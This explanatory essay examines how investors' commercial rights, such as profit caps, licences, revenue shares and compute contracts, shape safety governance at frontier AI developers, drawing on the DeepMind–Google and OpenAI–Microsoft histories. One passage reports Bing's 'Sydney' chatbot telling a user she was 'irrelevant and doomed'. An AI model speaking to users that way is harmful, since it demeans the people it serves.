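# How investors' commercial rights affect safety at frontier AI developers

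## What an investor can receive from an AI developer, and why safety is affected

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training such models costs more than a young company can usually earn, so since the mid-2010s a few far larger technology firms have supplied much of the money. In return they have taken shares, a cut of revenue, licences to the technology, or long contracts to supply computing power.

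These commercial deals can affect safety governance, meaning the people, rules and powers that can delay, change or stop the development or release of a model because of its risks. A delay costs somebody money, and contracts that the developer may have signed years earlier largely determine who loses it and what they can do about it.

### Why the suppliers are also investors

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that training the models of the day cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, relays press reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts showed $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft, which is both OpenAI's investor and its largest supplier of computing power.

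Anthropic appears to be in better financial health, but it needs money to meet its commitments. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $900.9 billion under purchase and lease contracts, mostly for computing, and that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at its third-quarter level of $16.8 billion would total about $67 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told prospective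 shareholders, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

Few firms own large enough data centres, and those that do have reasons to invest in AI developers as well as sell to them. The best evidence on those reasons comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer protection agency, which ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes "circular spending", in which a cloud company invests in a developer and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic had committed in return to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money,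 the company could still resell the new data-centre capacity or use it itself, so it stood to lose much less than the announced investment.

All three cloud companies also build their own AI models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model was competitive. They also distribute their partners' models through their cloud platforms and sometimes inside their own products. So a single firm can be a developer's shareholder, supplier, customer and rival, and it may want different things in each role. As a shareholder, it wants the developer to survive for decades, but its sales team may want the new model as soon as possible.

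### The rights

Take an imaginary developer, Alder, and an imaginary cloud company, Birch, which has put money into it.

A voting share gives its holder a claim on the company's value and a vote, mainly on who sits on the board. If Birch holds 30% of Alder's votes and dislikes a launch, it can help elect different directors at the next meeting, but it cannot cancel the launch. Non-voting stock carries a claim on value but no vote in the company's ordinary decisions. With 30% of Alder in non-voting stock, Birch receives 30% of the price if somebody buys the company, but has no say in who runs it.

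A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. Birch lends Alder $1 billion this way. Birch takes the shares if Alder's value triples. If Alder fails, Birch claims repayment alongside the other creditors, ahead of the shareholders.

A board seat lets an investor choose a director, who votes on the company's decisions and owes duties to the company as a whole. Birch's director could vote against a launch and be outvoted eight to one. An observer attends the meetings and reads the papers but doesn't vote. If Birch's observer hears in March that a model has failed a safety test, she can argue for or against a delay, but the directors can ignore her. A consent right is stronger because it bars the developer from taking listed steps unless the investor agrees. The list usually covers steps like selling the company or issuing new shares. If Alder's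 list includes "material changes to the business plan", Birch might be able to veto a long safety delay, even though neither side had safety in mind when their lawyers drafted that phrase.

A revenue share is a fixed percentage of sales that the developer pays to a partner, regardless of the developer's costs or profit. If Alder owes Birch 20% and sells $10 billion of services at a loss of $3 billion, Birch still collects $2 billion. An IP licence is a contractual right to use a developer's models, code or research methods without owning them. If Birch licenses Alder's model and builds it into its office software, Birch can keep selling that software after Alder has taken the model off its own website, unless the licence has a term on withdrawal.

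Exclusivity ties the developer to one partner for some activity. If Alder is allowed to rent computing power only from Birch, Alder's customers wait whenever Birch's data centres are full. Launch parity is a milder version. In at least one partnership the FTC studied, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

A compute commitment is a long-term contract to buy or rent chips or cloud capacity. The developer usually has to pay whether or not its sales grow. Alder owes Birch $5 billion a year until 2035, including any year in which Alder holds back its best model.

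The table describes each right on its own, with no special terms. "Costs" here means the losses the parties themselves suffer if the release goes badly.

| Right | Who gains from an early release | Who bears its costs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Holder, if the shares rise | Holder, up to what it paid | The board; voters can replace directors, but slowly |
| Non-voting shares | Holder, if the shares rise | Holder, up to what it paid | The board |
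| Convertible note | Lender, if conversion becomes profitable | Developer, which still owes the loan; lender, if the developer fails | The board, unless a default gives the lender power |
| Board seat | Investor that chose the director, through its other rights | Directors, in reputation and possible lawsuits | A majority of the board |
| Observer seat | Investor, through early knowledge | Nobody, from the seat alone | The board |
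| Consent right | Depends on the holder's other rights | Depends on the holder's other rights | The board, and the holder if launches are on the list |
| Revenue share | Partner, from the first sale | Developer, out of what remains | The board |
| IP licence | Licensee, which can sell the model too | Developer and licensee, each with its own customers | Each company, for its own products |
| Exclusivity | The exclusive partner | Developer, which has no second outlet | The board, and perhaps the partner by refusing to host the model |
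| Compute commitment | Supplier, whose customer can pay the bill | Developer, which pays in any case | The board, and perhaps the supplier by withholding capacity |

The public is missing from the third column only because of how the table defines costs. If a model helps someone cause a disaster, most of the damage may fall on people who hold none of these rights.

### Rights to money and rights to decide

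Cash-flow rights are rights to money from a company, such as a share of its profit, revenue or sale price. Control rights are rights to make or block decisions, such as votes, board seats and the power to refuse consent. Investors often hold both, but the two can be separated. Hart and Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) notes in a footnote that a firm can get a share of another firm's profits by contract, and needs to own the other firm only if it wants control of the assets. Anthropic has gone far in separating the two. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners, and other classes of shares that carry votes but no claim on money.

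Control matters mainly because no real contract covers every event. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract has no term on a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides.

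Their formal model has two dates. At the first, two firms sign a contract, and each manager then invests effort or money that is worth most inside the relationship. At the second, the firms bargain over the question they had not foreseen. Grossman and Hart assume that this bargaining goes smoothly, so the firms reach the efficient decision whoever owns the assets. Ownership determines how they divide the gains. But each manager anticipates this division and invests too little if the other side will take most of the return. Moving control from one firm to the other strengthens one manager's incentive to invest and weakens the other's, so in this theory no single owner is best in every case.

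Hart and Moore define ownership of an asset solely as the power to exclude other people from it. They imagine a chef who can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer, provided that the chef can cook on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, he can keep the others off it, so the chef needs his agreement as well as the customer's. The skipper therefore gets a third of the 240, even though a replacement could do his job just as well. The chef's third is 80, less than the 100 he would have to spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

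A developer that has adapted its models to one cloud company's chips cannot switch suppliers quickly, so the cloud company can ask for more whenever the developer needs something outside the contract. Economists call this hold-up. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), illustrates it with a power plant built beside a coal mine, where the plant's owner can protect itself by buying the mine. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which would be a partial step of that kind.

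The version of the theory closest to AI safety is *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992). It models a founder who has no money and cares about profit and other things, and a wealthy investor who cares only about profit. If the investor has full control, he may pursue profit at the expense of everything else the founder values, and she is too poor to pay him to stop. But a founder with full control may neglect profit, and then nobody invests. Under some assumptions, control should ideally depend on events. The founder has control when her other aims matter most relative to profit, and the investor has it when profit matters most, which is often when the business is doing badly.

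Venture capital contracts fit this pattern fairly well. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors often gain votes or board control if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. The triggers are financial because a court can check financial results. It is much harder to prove to a judge that a model is too dangerous to release, which probably helps explain why a safety trigger is difficult to write. A financial trigger can also work against caution, because a developer that holds back a product for safety reasons loses revenue and may therefore hand control to the party that cares least about the danger.

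The theory is limited because the bargain in these models is efficient only for the investor and the developer, who can still agree on a release that is bad for everyone else.

### A dangerous model a week before launch

Suppose that a week before launch, Alder's testers find that its new model can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. A repair will take three months. Alder's contract with Birch has terms on price, capacity and revenue, but none for this situation. The decision therefore belongs to whoever holds the residual right. For Alder's own launch, that is Alder's board, so Birch cannot order the release.

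Birch may well want an early launch, though. In an invented example that ignores running costs, three months of sales are worth $3 billion, Birch takes 20% of revenue, and launching now brings Alder an expected $4 billion in damages, refunds and lost customers. Alder would keep $2.4 billion of the sales and lose $1.6 billion overall, so it should wait. Birch would receive $600 million from the same launch. If it also owned 15% of Alder's shares, it would bear $240 million of Alder's loss and still come out $360 million ahead. Birch would prefer the delay only if it owned more than 37.5% of Alder's shares.

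If the other figures stay the same but most of the harm falls on people who will never manage to sue, Alder's own expected cost is only $1 billion. Alder then gains $1.4 billion by launching at once, and Birch gains as well, so no transfer of shares between them would give either a financial reason to wait. Better-aligned investors would not delay the launch. Someone would need the power to stop it and be willing to lose money by using that power.

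Alder owes the instalment on its compute commitment either way, so this sum excludes it. But the commitment matters if Alder is short of cash, because Alder may miss a payment without three months of sales, and it also needs extra computing power for the repair. Birch can offer Alder more time to pay in exchange for a board seat or a wider licence, or it can let Alder's directors worry about what it might do.

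An IP licence creates a more direct problem. If Birch already has a copy of the model and the right to sell it, Alder can no longer exclude Birch, so Alder's board can stop Alder's launch but not Birch's. Launch parity, however, might help. If Alder cannot release the model before it is available on Birch's cloud, and Birch's own safety staff refuse to host it, both launches could stall. The contract may also not cover whether Birch is allowed to refuse.

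### What the directors owe, and who can sue them

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. At least every two years, directors must also give shareholders a statement on how the company has promoted its purpose, but they need not publish it unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

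Until recently, it was unclear how this worked when control of a PBC was sold. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available for the shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. On 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a PBC have no such duty. They "can and must balance" the three interests, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026).

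The case of MPower Financing, a PBC, looks like an example of Aghion and Bolton's theory. The company was running short of cash and close to breaching the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered new financing that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted after taking advice and looking for other offers. Other shareholders sued and lost. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the plaintiffs had conceded the committee's independence and had not challenged how it balanced the other interests, so the statute protected its decision. The judge left open whether courts should in some cases ask if the balance was reasonable.

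That protection is broad. A director satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make her an interested party. A board that postpones Alder's launch for three months is therefore protected, even if the shareholders lose billions. But the statute does little to compel caution, and a board that reads the testers' report, discusses it properly and launches anyway is very probably protected too.

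The people at risk cannot enforce the balance either. Directors owe them no duty because of the public purpose, although someone injured by a product may have a claim under other laws. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion, 2% was worth roughly $19 billion, which left enforcement to a few very large investors. If Anthropic lists at the $70 to $78 a share it proposed, fewer than 29,000 shares would be enough. The threshold in the Delaware Code is based on shares rather than votes, so an investor with non-voting stock can qualify too.

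### Two claims, and the evidence for them

One claim is that commercial terms can substitute for safety governance. A partner that sells a model under its own name suffers when the model misbehaves, and an investor with tens of billions at stake has reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the developer. Non-voting stock can let a developer raise money without giving investors control over its decisions.

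The opposing claim is that the same terms weaken safety governance. Revenue shares and fixed bills reward speed, and a licence can put a second company in a position to release the model. Some investors also pay in instalments, each released only when the developer meets a target, and a developer waiting for its next instalment will listen to the investor even if the investor has no vote. Both claims could be true of different clauses in one contract. The useful cases are those in which safety and making money conflicted, because they can show whether an investor used its rights and, if so, which of the two it favoured.

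It is hard to establish what investors receive from AI developers because most of the contracts are private. FTC staff read many internal documents, but confidentiality rules required them to combine or anonymise what they found. Their report often refers to "at least one partnership" without naming it, and they redacted whole passages, as well as part of a sentence on what one cloud company could advise its partner about. The documents they read also go no later than September 2024.

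The rest comes from company announcements, securities filings, court exhibits and the press. Filings are the most reliable source for numbers, since a company can be sued for misleading its investors, but companies leave out a good deal. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Amazon did not disclose its percentage stake in Anthropic or the terms on which its notes would convert into shares. Court documents revealed that Google held roughly 14%, with a contractual ceiling of 15%. Informal pressure is even harder to trace. If an investor calls to ask for an earlier launch date, none of these records will show the call unless someone leaks it or a court orders the companies to disclose it.

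## Early contracts that tried to protect safety: DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014–2022

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), for $600 million. AGI is a hypothetical AI system that could do intellectual work at least as well as people. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted Google's money and computers but did not want Google alone to control AGI, so they asked for safety terms as part of the sale. In 2019 OpenAI instead limited how much its investors could earn and left a nonprofit in charge of the company.

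### What DeepMind's founders got from Google

Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. It had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating and expected DeepMind to remain a separate entity inside Google. Google bought out the early investors and became the only shareholder.

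The press knew from the start that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. IEET's *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, a commentary from early 2014, compared DeepMind to a gun seller who first checks that the buyer will be a responsible owner. The comparison is slightly off, because DeepMind's founders wanted to keep a say after the sale, which a gun seller doesn't have.

A stronger term became public only in 2019. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that in the year before the purchase the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It reportedly gave a panel called the Ethics Board control over DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, so Google could not take over that technology on its own. In terms of Grossman and Hart's theory, Google bought the right to decide whatever the contracts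 left open, and the founders used a written term to exclude the asset they cared about most from that right.

The evidence for this is thin. One anonymous source described the contract, and another said that all three founders sat on the panel. Neither company had published the agreement or the members' names when Hodson wrote. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Hodson does not report any decisions by the panel.

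The agreement may also have applied to very little, because it reportedly covered AGI, which nobody had built. Google seems to have had an owner's ordinary right to make decisions about everything DeepMind made in those years.

### Health care, and the talks that ended in 2021

Google used that right in health care. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in February 2016 to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. Because Streams needed patient records, he also created an Independent Review Panel, separate from the Ethics Board, of senior people from British health care and technology. He promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

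In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later the public learned that DeepMind Health would join it. Documents released under freedom of information law show that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in its other products. It is therefore debatable whether anyone broke Suleyman's promise, but DeepMind had clearly lost the division.

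The review panel could not have prevented this. One member, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was mostly for show, and that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of the incident. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it by saying that its members owed DeepMind no confidentiality and could criticise the company openly. That freedom has some value, and board observers usually lack it, but the panel, like an observer, had no vote.

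DeepMind's losses weakened its position further. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff alone and billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million. The founders still had some bargaining power, because many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have left with him. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had so far not interfered much with DeepMind. That may have been due more to Google's need for those researchers than to any contract.

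DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for firmer legal protection, but Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had failed. According to The Verge's summary of her story, the founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, and suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) mentions a partial spin-out as another option. Google answered that this made no sense given how much money it had already invested. The talks ended in late April 2021.

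Singh reports that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. This may have been the panel from the Review Agreement, in which case Google had gained a majority on it, or a new board, in which case it is unclear what happened to the old one. Either way, most of the reviewers now worked for the company that stood to profit from the research. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined organisation.

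There is no publicly known case from these years of Google releasing a dangerous model over DeepMind's objections. If the founders made a mistake, it was in their timing. They could have refused to sell in 2013, but by 2021 they were asking Google to give up control it had already paid for, while they still depended on it for money and computers.

### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI, by contrast, was already a nonprofit and needed investors. Its founders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had set it up in 2015 with donations. In August 2017, Altman asked Microsoft for a large amount of computing power. According to court exhibits described by the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's cloud executives calculated the cost and were reluctant to agree. One of them, Jason Zander, told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter".

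In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and most of its staff moved there (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and talented people, and it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first. It therefore created one, called "capped profit", which capped each investor's return at a fixed multiple of its investment and gave anything above the cap to the OpenAI nonprofit. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later ones to be lower.

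In addition to the cap, OpenAI gave its nonprofit's board control of the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake at any one time. Where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote, including on whether to pay investors at all. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors then got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would suffer.

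The voting rule mattered because three of the eight directors worked for the company, and Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor. It isn't clear whether the foundation's stake counted as his own.

In the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, a later subsidiary through which Microsoft held its interest, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money and see no return. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest all its cash in its work.

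On paper this is stronger than the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation, because OpenAI's investors had agreed that their interests would come second. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, describes the 2019 design as a way to take private money while keeping a legally enforceable duty to the public. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, similarly said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that the arrangement was "very carefully structured" to protect the nonprofit's control. The same article quotes Michael Labriola, a lawyer who has advised another AI company on fundraising, as saying that OpenAI would be worth significantly more to investors without that control. Investors evidently believed that the nonprofit might use its control.

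The duty to put OpenAI's mission first had a weak legal basis. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI created the duty by contract, in the operating agreement, and people who write a contract can usually rewrite it. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes". If the nonprofit's directors agreed to weaken the terms, the main outsiders with authority to object were the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

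### How a cap changes an investor's preferences

Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a developer under a 100-fold cap, so it can receive at most $100 billion. A cautious plan is certain to give the developer $80 billion to pay out. A fast plan would give it either $400 billion or nothing, with equal chances. For simplicity, suppose also that there is only one investor and that it cares only about its average payoff.

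Without a cap, the fast plan gives the investor an even chance of $400 billion or nothing. That is worth $200 billion on average, so the investor prefers it to the cautious plan, which pays a certain $80 billion. The cap reduces the payoff from success to $100 billion but leaves the loss from failure unchanged. The fast plan is then worth only $50 billion on average, so the investor prefers the cautious plan.

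| Average payoff | Cautious plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Investor without a cap | $80 billion | $200 billion |
| Investor with a $100 billion cap | $80 billion | $50 billion |
| Nonprofit, which receives the excess | $0 | $150 billion |

The bottom row of the table shows a problem with the design. If the fast plan succeeds, the nonprofit receives the $300 billion above the cap, and if it fails, the nonprofit receives no less than it would have under the cautious plan. The directors control the company, and if they considered only the nonprofit's income, they would choose the fast plan. So the cap removes the investor's financial reason to gamble but gives one to the nonprofit. OpenAI's structure works only if the directors would turn down an expected $150 billion because the fast plan is too dangerous. They might, since they can't keep the money themselves, but then the safety would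 come from the directors, and the cap would only give investors less reason to oppose them.

The level of the cap also matters. For caps between $80 billion and $400 billion, the fast plan is worth half the cap to the investor, so the two plans are equally attractive at a cap of $160 billion. At $200 billion, the investor prefers the fast plan again because it is worth $100 billion and the other plan is worth $80 billion, even though the cap halves the investor's largest possible gain. At $400 billion or above, the cap has no effect.

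A 100-fold cap is just as useless if the likely returns are too small to reach it. Suppose the cautious plan returns $8 billion and the fast plan returns either $40 billion or nothing, with equal probability. The investor values the fast plan at $20 billion and prefers it with or without the cap. TechCrunch raised a similar worry on the day OpenAI announced the structure, noting that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after generating $1 billion.

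OpenAI defended its first cap as "commensurate with the risks", and this argument has considerable merit. An investor who will either reach the cap or lose everything needs a 1% chance of success to break even on average with a 100-fold cap, and a 10% chance with a tenfold cap. In 2019 OpenAI had no products and about 100 employees, and a cap low enough to change investors' behaviour might have left it with no investors. OpenAI also expected that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors.

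Even a low cap would do little about smaller conflicts. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, capping Birch's investment returns at many billions of dollars would not reduce the $600 million in revenue that Birch stood to gain from an early release, or make Birch take the harm to outsiders into account.

### Microsoft's money

Microsoft became interested again in late 2018. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had dinner with Altman that November and heard about the capped-profit structure, which he later called "surprising and interesting" in testimony. In June 2019 he and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, sent Microsoft's board a memo asking it to approve a $1 billion investment. One reason Microsoft backed OpenAI was competition with Google, which owned DeepMind. According to GeekWire, Scott warned in the memo that Google had pulled ahead by using its own infrastructure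 to train AI.

The companies announced the deal in July. OpenAI got much more money than donors had provided, and Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. OpenAI still needed far more. In October, Altman said that it would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019).

The partnership fitted poorly with OpenAI's statement in March that it would focus exclusively on developing new AI technologies rather than commercial products. OpenAI had also said that it hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that there was no contradiction. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that if licensing something would be contrary to the mission, "we won't do it".

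The financial terms came out years later, mainly because Musk sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers on both early investments. According to the filing, Scott told Nadella in 2018 that the structure capped returns at $500 billion, but the contract Microsoft signed in 2019 capped them at only 20 times its $1 billion investment. Microsoft asked OpenAI to leave this figure out of the public announcement, and OpenAI agreed. Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote in an internal email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She evidently did not expect it to affect Microsoft's decisions much.

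In March 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion, with its return capped at six times that amount. Neither company announced the investment. The 2019 licence had covered a single model, but under the new terms Microsoft could commercialise any model that OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI. The two companies agreed to share revenue from the resulting products, and Microsoft could place up to ten of its employees at OpenAI. Three months later Microsoft released its first product to use OpenAI's technology, GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code.

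This account comes from Musk's side of a lawsuit that a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The multiples, at least, are probably right. The caps in the filing, including the one on a further $10 billion in 2023, add up to exactly $92 billion. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that gave the same amount as the target return on all its investments in OpenAI. *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026) also reports this figure.

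| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Multiple | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | | $92 billion |

OpenAI had therefore done what it said it would in 2019 and lowered the multiple as the risk fell, from 100 for the first investors to 20 and then 6. But in 2023 it loosened Microsoft's $92 billion cap by letting it rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. If the $100 billion cap in the worked example grew by 20% a year, it would pass $160 billion with the third increase, and the investor would want the fast plan again. With the eighth increase it would pass $400 billion and stop having any effect.

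A rising cap could help safety by making investors more patient. An investor that is confident of reaching a fixed cap wants its money quickly, because $100 billion in five years is worth more than $100 billion in ten. If the cap grows faster than the investor's money would grow elsewhere, the investor has no financial reason to hurry, as long as it trusts the developer to eventually earn the larger sum. I have seen no sign that either company had this in mind.

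The nonprofit had more reason to complain about the increases. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target returns. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total, and Microsoft's was 15 times as large. OpenAI had promised the nonprofit the excess in 2019, but the nonprofit would receive it only after all these returns were paid, and each 20% increase raised the amount that had to be paid first. Nadella replied that anyone writing down "92" (in billions of dollars) as Microsoft's return should also write "zero" or "negative", because Microsoft could have lost everything. He has a point about 2019, but it's harder to see why the limit had to keep rising after 2025.

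The cap was too high to matter much when OpenAI was small, and OpenAI has since replaced the capped interests with conventional shares, according to its *Our structure*. By May 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion and Microsoft held about 27% of it, so the $92 billion limit would have cost Microsoft a great deal if it had still applied.

### What the cap left out

For safety, the 2021 licence was probably more important than the cap. Brockman's defence in 2019 was that OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if licensing it went against its mission. If Musk's lawyers describe the 2021 terms correctly, OpenAI gave up that choice for every model short of AGI that it developed during the agreement. Its board could still decide not to build a model, or delay OpenAI's own launch, but Microsoft had a right to commercialise any such model that OpenAI did build. Microsoft's directors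 had not promised to put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their own shareholders. The cap applied to Microsoft's return on its investment, and nothing in the filing suggests that it also limited Microsoft's earnings from its own products, such as Copilot.

The DeepMind agreement had a similar gap. In both cases the developer withheld rights to AGI but gave the investor rights to most of what came before it. This makes sense if the danger arrives all at once, with a system that everyone recognises as AGI. It helps much less if a model well short of AGI can cause serious harm. As reported, neither contract had a term for such a model.

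The contracts also could not remove OpenAI's need for more money. In the filing, Musk's lawyers claim that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion in 2019 but settled on $1 billion in the hope that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". They also claim that Microsoft later told Altman that OpenAI needed to generate $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion, and that OpenAI expanded the team that took its products to market to meet that target. The lawyers chose these details to make Microsoft look bad, and neither is evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety test. But they describe influence that the 2019 structure did not address. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board and no right to demand a profit, so OpenAI could lawfully have ignored its wishes if it was prepared to do without the next $10 billion. The two companies began negotiating that investment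 in the summer of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Nadella urged Altman to release a paid version.

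## Microsoft's role in the Bing launch and the OpenAI board crisis, 2023

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In February, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, reportedly despite OpenAI's warnings. In November, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, and reinstated him five days later. Elon Musk's lawsuit made many private messages from that week public, so this conflict is better documented than most dealings between a developer and its investor.

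### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board for reviewing risky releases, the Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they established in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described it in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Any model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a joint review before its first release or its use in a further product. For each review, staff documented how they had found, measured and reduced the model's risks, sometimes with results from outside testers. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks.

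The joint board was an improvement on the DeepMind agreement, which reportedly covered only AGI, because it reviewed models that the companies were about to sell, including GPT-4. But both companies stood to profit from a launch, and in describing the board, Microsoft didn't explain what happened if they disagreed or if one of them went ahead without asking.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, before OpenAI had released the model. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. One independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central, which also relays the Journal's reporting.

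It is less clear which model people in India were using. By late November 2022, some of them were complaining on a Microsoft forum about a chatbot code-named Sydney. Semafor reported that it had told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wanted Microsoft to remove it or fix it completely. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models", and told Futurism much the same. The rude chatbot may therefore have run on an older model, and the GPT-4 test may have been separate. Microsoft missed the complaints. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its web services, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had overlooked some cases.

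### The Bing launch

Microsoft presented the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI had warned Microsoft beforehand. According to *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, Business Standard's account of that report, OpenAI warned about the risks of launching a search chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4, whose answers were inconsistent.

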